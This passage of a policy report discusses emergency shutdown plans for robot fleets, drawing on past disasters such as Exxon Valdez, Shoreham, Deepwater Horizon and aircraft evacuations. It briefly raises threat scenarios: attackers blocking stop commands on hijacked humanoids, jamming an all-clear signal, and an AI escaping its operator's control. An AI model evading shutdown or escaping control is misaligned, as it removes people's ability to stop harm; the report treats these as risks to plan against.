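Robot failures in warehouses would cause harm more slowly. Suppose robots handle 60% of the goods going to food shops, and the shops hold three days' stock. If warehouse staff keep the other 40% moving, the shops would run out after five days. A week's stop could be a disaster, but a stop of a few hours would barely matter to shoppers, so warehouses are a good place to start when officials are unsure.

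The order might also fail to stop the dangerous robots. If attackers control 1,000 of 50,000 humanoids and block the stop command on those, the order halts only the 49,000 harmless ones. The hijacked robots would at least be easier to spot, since any robot still moving would be suspect.

The minister has to weigh these side effects against the danger of waiting. Suppose the order would probably cause five deaths through delayed ambulances and missed care, but would prevent 100 deaths if the attack were real. It then saves lives on average whenever the chance of a real attack is above 5%. A targeted order that causes half a death on average is worth giving whenever that chance is above 0.5%, provided it reaches the right robots. Gruetzemacher similarly argues that leaders are more likely to authorise a shutdown when they know its harm will be manageable.

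A plan should therefore offer steps between doing nothing and stopping everything. Officials could first freeze software updates, then ban dangerous tasks, then have robots park or sit down, starting with the affected models. Another useful step, included in the American bill, is to move a service to a backup or an earlier version of the AI. If a recent update caused the failures, restoring the previous software might fix them without stopping the robots for long.

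### The civil-liberties objection

A government that can stop robots in an emergency can also misuse that power. It could ground drones filming a protest, or disable a machine that a disabled person relies on. Participants in two of the Robot Insurgency runs raised concerns about security and civil rights when they discussed putting shutdown switches in many products. A government could also use a register of robots to watch their owners. The American bill adds to these concerns by exempting the non-public information that companies submit from freedom-of-information laws. A company could appeal against an order, but asking the secretary to reconsider wouldn't suspend it.

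Supporters can reply that governments will act in a crisis with or without a specific law. In San Francisco, the mayor simply phoned Waymo's chief executive. A written law can limit what officials may ask for and require them to explain their requests afterwards. Under Sobel's amendment, ministers would have to give Parliament their reasons within seven days, and the High Court could cancel requirements or order compensation in some cases.

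These safeguards are helpful but slow. An order should also cover only named models and tasks, and expire after perhaps 48 hours unless a judge renews it. The government should publish every order once it is safe to do so. Robots that people need for medical care should be exempt unless the robots are a danger, because compensation months later would not help someone who had been unable to get out of bed.

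### Whether ordinary emergency plans are enough

Some governments would rather use the plans they already have, such as Australia, which intends to handle AI incidents within its existing crisis framework. There is a good case for this. Ambulance crews treat injuries the same way whatever caused them, cyber agencies already investigate hacking, and officials with a separate plan for every new technology would have many plans that they never practise.

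The Strategist responds that cyber plans can call in the wrong people. Australia's definition of a cyber incident concerns the confidentiality, integrity or availability of computer systems and data. An AI that escapes its operator's control may not meet that definition, because there may have been no break-in. A robot model that starts handing knives to children after an update is a similar case. The cyber agency might find no intruder and close the case, but the manufacturer's engineers are the people who could fix the problem.

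A small trial by Mengesha and colleagues provides some support for both sides. Existing institutions could partly cope with AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological threats, but were much less prepared for loss of control. Chatham House, a London think tank, suggests a compromise in which international bodies add AI-specific updates to their existing crisis arrangements.

The middle course seems best for robots. The national disaster plan could keep its usual chain of command and add a short annex with the register, the makers' emergency contacts, the shutdown steps and the list of exempt machines. Officials could test the annex cheaply by calling every maker at three in the morning and asking each to stop one test robot. They would learn how many makers answer, how long each robot takes to stop, and which makers need attention first.

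## Judging an emergency plan by the record of past disasters

No country has had thousands of robots fail at once, so nobody knows which emergency plans for robots would work. Oil companies, nuclear plant operators, airlines and rocket makers have planned for disasters for much longer, and some have had to use their plans in a real disaster. Regulators had approved several plans that could not have worked.

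### Fantasy documents

In *Lee Clarke on the Disaster Response—or Lack Thereof—in the Gulf*, the sociologist Lee Clarke uses the term *fantasy documents* for emergency plans in which organisations promise more than they can deliver and rely on wishful thinking instead of experience. These plans reassure the public but don't help in an emergency.

Emergency planners are not necessarily lying. According to Guillén's (2001) review of Clarke's book on the subject, the plans come out of conflicts among companies, regulators, courts and protest groups. Planners also treat a rare disaster as a larger version of a familiar one. An electricity company that often repairs storm damage, for example, may plan for a reactor accident in much the same way. The US Postal Service even had a plan for nuclear war, which led members of Congress to ask who would be left to write letters.

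### Exxon Valdez: equipment that wasn't ready

On 24 March 1989, the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran onto a reef in Prince William Sound, Alaska, and spilled about 260,000 barrels of oil. Alyeska, the oil companies' pipeline consortium, had the main plan for responding to a spill there. State regulators had made Alyeska include a scenario for a 200,000-barrel spill, so the planners had considered an accident of nearly that size.

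Clarke (1989), in *Organizational Foresight and the Exxon Oil Spill*, found that Alyeska had assumed almost perfect conditions in its emergency plan. It assumed that the sea would be calm, communications would never fail and every agency would cooperate. It expected crews to surround the ship with floating barriers within five hours and recover half the oil at sea, with only 5% remaining in the environment.

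The sea was calm for the first two days, but the equipment wasn't ready. Alyeska's only barge for carrying the barriers was out of use and its barriers had been taken ashore, which delayed the barge by ten hours. Crews did not surround the ship until at least 35 hours after the accident. They had 4,000 gallons of dispersant, a chemical that breaks up oil, but needed nearly 500,000. On the third day a storm stopped the work. Clarke doubts that any number of barriers could have contained so much oil.

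Alyeska argued that it had never hidden these limits. Polasek told Alaska's spill commission that reviewers knew even a 4,000-barrel spill would reach the shore in ideal conditions (*Statement of Theo L. Polasek*, 1989). If so, the regulators share the blame, because they approved the plan anyway.

*A Report to the President* blames the complacency that followed more than 8,700 oil shipments without a serious incident. By the rule of three, that record could not rule out a serious spill once in every 2,900 shipments, or about once every four years at the rate tankers were sailing.

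Local fishing crews did better than the official response at Sawmill Bay, which has an important salmon hatchery. They bought barriers from as far away as Japan and Europe and kept the oil out of the bay.

### Shoreham: a warning that took 93 minutes

The Long Island Lighting Company built the Shoreham nuclear plant in New York, but Suffolk County and later the state refused to help plan an evacuation. The company therefore gave its own employees and contractors the jobs that local officials would normally do. An appeal decision from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, records an earlier ruling that the company had no legal authority to carry out important parts of this plan. The county made it a crime to play the role of an official in the drill for the plan, according to *Shoreham Nuclear Plant*, a White House memo.

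LILCO held the drill on 13 February 1986. Inspectors from FEMA, the federal emergency agency, gave staff problems without advance notice. NRC's *Initial Decision (Emergency Plan Exercise)* (1988) describes the drill.

At 10:40 an inspector reported that a gravel truck and three cars were blocking a road. The coordinator who received the message tried to verify it before telling his colleagues. The person in charge of the evacuation heard about the blockage 93 minutes later, and only because an inspector told him. Staff sent one tow truck for all four vehicles.

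At 11:04 an inspector reported an overturned truck leaking fuel. Staff took nearly an hour and a half to start calling the fire department. The road crew took more than three hours to arrive, and by then the inspector who had been waiting at the scene had left.

LILCO blamed one coordinator's mistakes and the way FEMA had introduced the messages, and pointed out that staff rerouted traffic quickly once the right person knew. But a plan is bad if one person can delay it for an hour and a half, and the NRC's licensing board found communication failures throughout the organisation.

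The plan also depended on how the public would behave. The survey study *Planning for spontaneous evacuation during a radiological emergency* estimated that 39% of Long Island's population would leave without being told to, including people at least 25 miles from the plant. These extra evacuees could have blocked the roads for those in most danger. But the NRC later examined more than 60 large American evacuations and concluded that people leaving unnecessarily had no significant effect on traffic. Past evacuations are stronger evidence than a survey of what people expect to do, though none of these followed a reactor accident.

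In June 1988 LILCO held another exercise. FEMA found no deficiencies, although some areas still needed correction, so practice had apparently helped. By then opposition and rising costs had nearly ended the project. Lochbaum (2012) recounts in *Fission Stories #74* that LILCO agreed to give up the plant six weeks before it received an operating licence. Shoreham never had an accident, so it is weaker evidence for Clarke's idea than the *Exxon Valdez* spill.

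### Deepwater Horizon: skimmers with nowhere to put the oil

The Deepwater Horizon disaster is a useful test of Clarke's idea because it happened after his book came out in 1999. On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the drilling rig killed 11 workers, and BP's well leaked oil into the Gulf of Mexico for 87 days.

BP had planned for a leak of up to 250,000 barrels a day, about four times the highest estimate of the real flow. It also claimed that its skimmers, vessels that collect oil from the surface, could recover 491,721 barrels a day. Legal Planet's *Another information gap in the Gulf* (2010) notes that BP had storage for less than 300,000 barrels. At the claimed rate, the storage would have filled within 15 hours.

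After 11 weeks the skimmers had collected 67,143 barrels, which would have taken little more than three hours at the claimed rate. According to IADC's *BP's Role*, BP also had no tested way to stop a deep-water blowout except drilling a relief well, which takes months. PEER's *Did Anyone Actually Read BP's Oil Spill Response Plan?* reports that the plan listed walruses among the Gulf's sensitive wildlife.

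During the spill, Clarke predicted that crews would recover less than 20% of the oil. *Federal Interagency Group Issues Peer-Reviewed 'Oil Budget' Technical Documentation* (2010) estimated that skimmers collected 3% and equipment at the well captured 17%. That adds up to 20%, so his prediction was slightly too pessimistic. But BP developed much of the equipment at the well after the blowout, so its most successful measure was not part of the original plan.

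Oil-spill planning works for smaller accidents. According to a Coast Guard report, the American response system dealt effectively with about 1,500 spills a year. Crews get plenty of practice with these, and a small spill on sheltered water is much easier to contain. In an interview with Grist, Clarke praised planning in the chemical industry and at airlines.

### Are some accidents inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that even good planning can't prevent every disaster. He developed the argument after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Perrow thought that serious accidents were inevitable in systems that are both *interactively complex*, meaning that their parts affect one another in ways operators can't foresee, and *tightly coupled*, meaning that one failure leads to the next before anyone can intervene. *Book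 Review* explains that he called these accidents "normal" because they come from the nature of the system, even if they are rare.

Perrow also saw that such systems need two kinds of management that are hard to combine in one organisation. Their complexity requires people on the spot who can improvise, but their tight coupling requires strict central control, because there is no time to discuss what to do.

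Researchers including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts replied that some organisations, such as air traffic control centres and aircraft carriers, do dangerous work with few serious accidents. These *high-reliability organisations* train constantly, look for small problems and let whoever knows most about a problem decide what to do. On a carrier, even a junior sailor can halt landings after spotting a danger on the deck. Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, is also more confident than Perrow that better engineering and management can prevent such accidents, according to *High reliability organizations* (2019).

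The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. He found many near misses, although the absence of an accidental nuclear war had seemed to favour the high-reliability view. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard in Minnesota mistook a bear climbing a fence for an intruder, shot at it and raised the alarm. A wiring fault at a base in Wisconsin turned the alarm into an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer stopped them on the runway.

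Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory explained the record better. Extra safeguards had sometimes created new dangers, and organisations had hidden mistakes instead of learning from them. The dispute is hard to settle, since Perrow's supporters can point to any accident and their opponents to any long period without one. Robot makers can still use advice from both sides by simplifying a fleet, loosening its connections, and training staff to notice and report trouble.

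Crop-spraying drones that each work over a separate field don't look much like Perrow's systems, because if one stops, the others can carry on. Robotaxis come closer, especially in a blackout, when cars, traffic lights, remote assistants and ambulances affect one another. The closest match is probably a large fleet of humanoids that depend on one cloud model and install updates automatically. Its maker can loosen the coupling by updating a few robots at a time and letting them do simple work without the cloud.

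### Predicted and actual nuclear accidents

Nuclear power is a rare case in which engineers predicted how often disasters would happen and there is now enough experience to check the prediction. In 1975 a US government study estimated that a reactor of the kind then in use had about a one-in-20,000 chance of a meltdown each year. Power reactors worldwide have since reached a combined total of roughly 20,000 years of operation, so the estimate would imply about one meltdown so far.

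The actual number depends on what one counts.

| What counts | Number | Average rate |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents with a very large release of radiation: Chernobyl and Fukushima | 2 | One in 10,000 reactor-years |
| The same accidents and Three Mile Island | 3 | One in 6,700 |
| Reactors that melted down in those three accidents | 5 | One in 4,000 |
| Those reactors, plus partial meltdowns at Fermi 1 in the United States and two reactors at Saint-Laurent in France | 8 | One in 2,500 |

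If the expected number of accidents were one, there would be about an 8% chance of three or more. The chance of five or more meltdowns would be only 0.4% if each were independent, but they weren't, because one tsunami caused all three at Fukushima. Three accidents are therefore a reason to suspect the estimate was too low, though they don't prove it.

Defenders of nuclear power object that the 1975 study did not cover Chernobyl's unusual Soviet design and that plants have become safer. Both points are fair, but the lack of accidents since Fukushima is only weak evidence of improvement. At the old rate of one accident in 6,700 reactor-years, there would still be about a 40% chance of no accidents in the roughly 6,000 reactor-years since 2011.

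Whether to count accidents or failed reactors depends on the purpose of the count. A government deciding how often it may have to evacuate a region should count accidents. An operator deciding how many emergency pumps to buy should count failed reactors, because several may fail together. A robot maker needs to know both how often its fleet will fail and how many robots will stop each time.

### Evacuating an airliner

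Some of the best evidence that preparation works comes from airline accidents. In July 1989 a United Airlines plane that had lost its normal flight controls crashed at Sioux City, Iowa, and 184 of the 296 people on board survived. Local emergency services had rehearsed a large airliner crash two years earlier. They were also lucky, because the crash happened in daylight, hospitals were changing shifts and had extra staff, and a National Guard unit was on duty at the airport.

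Before a large airliner can carry passengers, its maker has to show that everyone could get out in 90 seconds. The usual demonstration takes place in the dark with a full load of people and no more than half the exits usable, and the passengers don't know which exits will open. In 2006, 873 people left an Airbus A380 in 78 seconds. But these demonstrations involve no real fire or smoke, and the volunteers have little reason to panic or stop for their bags.

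On 2 January 2024, a Japan Airlines Airbus A350 hit a coast guard plane while landing at Tokyo's Haneda airport and caught fire. All 379 people on the airliner survived, but five of the six on the coast guard plane died. Japan Airlines said the last person left the airliner 18 minutes after landing, 12 times the 90 seconds the rule allows. Only three of the eight exits were safe to use. The announcement system had failed, so the crew shouted and used megaphones. A flight attendant at the back could not reach the cockpit and decided to open an exit without an order.

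The 90-second figure was therefore a poor forecast, but the preparation behind it still helped. Unlike Alyeska, the industry had tested its equipment with real people and assumed that many exits would be unusable. Crews also practised evacuations regularly.

The Haneda fire is no reason to relax the time limit, because the passengers were fortunate that it took so long to fill the cabin. In 1985 a Boeing 737 caught fire during take-off at Manchester, England. The plane never left the ground, but 55 people died, most of them from smoke.

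### Destroying a rocket that goes off course

A flight termination system destroys an off-course rocket, or shuts down its engines, before it can reach a populated area. The system is separate from the rocket's main controls. Traditionally, the command came from a safety officer at the launch range who didn't work for the company launching the rocket. Many rockets now carry a computer that triggers the system automatically, using limits that engineers set before launch.

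The approach has a good record. The United States licensed its first commercial launch in 1989, and no licensed launch killed a bystander over the next three decades. The termination systems were only part of the reason, since keeping people away from the flight path also helped.

The self-destruct system on SpaceX's Starship acted too slowly on the rocket's first full test flight, in April 2023. When the rocket began to tumble, the system fired its explosives as intended, but the rocket stayed in one piece for about another 40 seconds. It was over the sea and nobody was hurt. The US aviation regulator did not allow another launch until SpaceX had completed a list of corrections, including changes to this system. On the next flight, in November, the system destroyed the upper stage after a fault.

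SpaceX's command and detonators worked, but the rocket still took too long to break up. A robot maker could make the same mistake by timing how long a stop command takes to reach a robot. It should measure the time until the robot is sitting down with its motors off.

### Five questions for a robot plan

These cases suggest five questions to ask about any emergency plan for robots:

1. Do the numbers of people and machines add up?
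2. Has the operator rehearsed the plan without warning its staff?
3. Does the plan still work without power or communications?
4. Who can stop operations when stopping would cost money?
5. Has the operator fixed the faults that the last exercise revealed?

The plan for a warehouse fire with 50 of the example robots does well on some of these and badly on others.

The plan allows bays up to 30 metres away, but a robot would need its whole minute to walk that far. If putting down a crate takes ten seconds and sitting takes five, the robot has time to walk only about 22 metres. The site should add bays, because robots farther than that from a bay would end up sitting in the aisles that people need to escape.

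The maker's emergency line has a similar problem. Three specialists are enough for one fire. But if an earthquake set off alarms at 40 warehouses and each call took ten minutes, the specialists would need more than two hours to answer every call.

The site plans to practise with the Wi-Fi off and without the shift leader, but staff would know the date. LILCO's employees also knew the date of their exercise and still struggled with problems they hadn't expected. The warehouse should hold at least one drill a year that only the fire service and a few safety observers know about. An observer could block the way to one bay and see whether anyone notices.

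The plan is well suited to a loss of power and communications, a weakness at Fukushima, because it includes a battery-powered "all clear" transmitter and a paper floor plan. The staff should also rehearse without calling the maker, in case the phones are down.

Commercial pressure is a bigger weakness, because only the shift leader can stop all 50 robots and probably has to meet delivery targets. Clarke notes that the Deepwater Horizon rig cost nearly a million dollars a day and was already overdue at another site. A warehouse faces less pressure, but an hour's stoppage before a holiday could still be expensive. Any worker should be able to send all the robots to their bays, as a junior sailor can halt landings on an aircraft carrier, and nobody should lose pay for doing so by honest mistake. The safety manager decides when to restart, so they should not report to whoever is responsible for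 deliveries.

The last question can't be answered yet because the site hasn't held an exercise. After the first one, the site should assign each fault to a named person with a deadline, then repeat the part of the exercise that went wrong. A written promise to fix a fault isn't enough. Waymo's emergency hotline, for example, failed in June 2025 and again in the December blackout.

The plan should not go into use until the site has added the bays and completed at least one unannounced drill. Even then, passing all five questions would not prove that the plan works, because the questions come from a few famous disasters and a future robot failure may expose a weakness that none of them covers.

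### Where the comparison breaks down

Robots differ from airliners and reactors most in how often they change. An airliner or a reactor keeps the same basic design for decades, so last year's drill is still good evidence. If a robot maker sends an update every month and a warehouse holds one full drill a year, the robots will get nearly a dozen updates between drills. An update that improves balance might also make the robots sit down more slowly, and staff might not find out until there is a fire.

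The site therefore needs a short test after every update. Five robots could receive the alarm signal, put down their loads, walk to their bays and sit. If they all did this in time, the other 45 could follow. The test would take a few minutes and could happen at the end of a shift. Any update that changes how the robots walk or respond to alarms should require another full drill.

Frequent updates also help, because a maker can correct a software fault in thousands of robots within days. Older industries often have to replace equipment one machine at a time.

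Emergency plans are also easier to test for robots than for nuclear reactors. A company can stop 50 robots on an ordinary workday, but nobody can melt down a reactor to see whether an evacuation works. The company therefore has much less excuse for relying on an untested plan.

However, the people around robots are less prepared. Airline crews train together and can direct the passengers, while a family at home may never have read the robot's instructions. Airlines have also long had a way to learn from near misses. Clarke told Grist that pilots can report them anonymously and without fear of punishment. Robot makers would need a similar system for owners and visitors as well as employees.

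Finally, unlike a storm, an attacker can study an emergency plan and exploit it. Someone who knew that the warehouse robots go to their bays when they lose the "all clear" signal could stop work at any time by jamming it. The site would have to publish enough of the plan for firefighters to do their jobs, keep the radio details private, and have a red team attack the plan before the robots start work.
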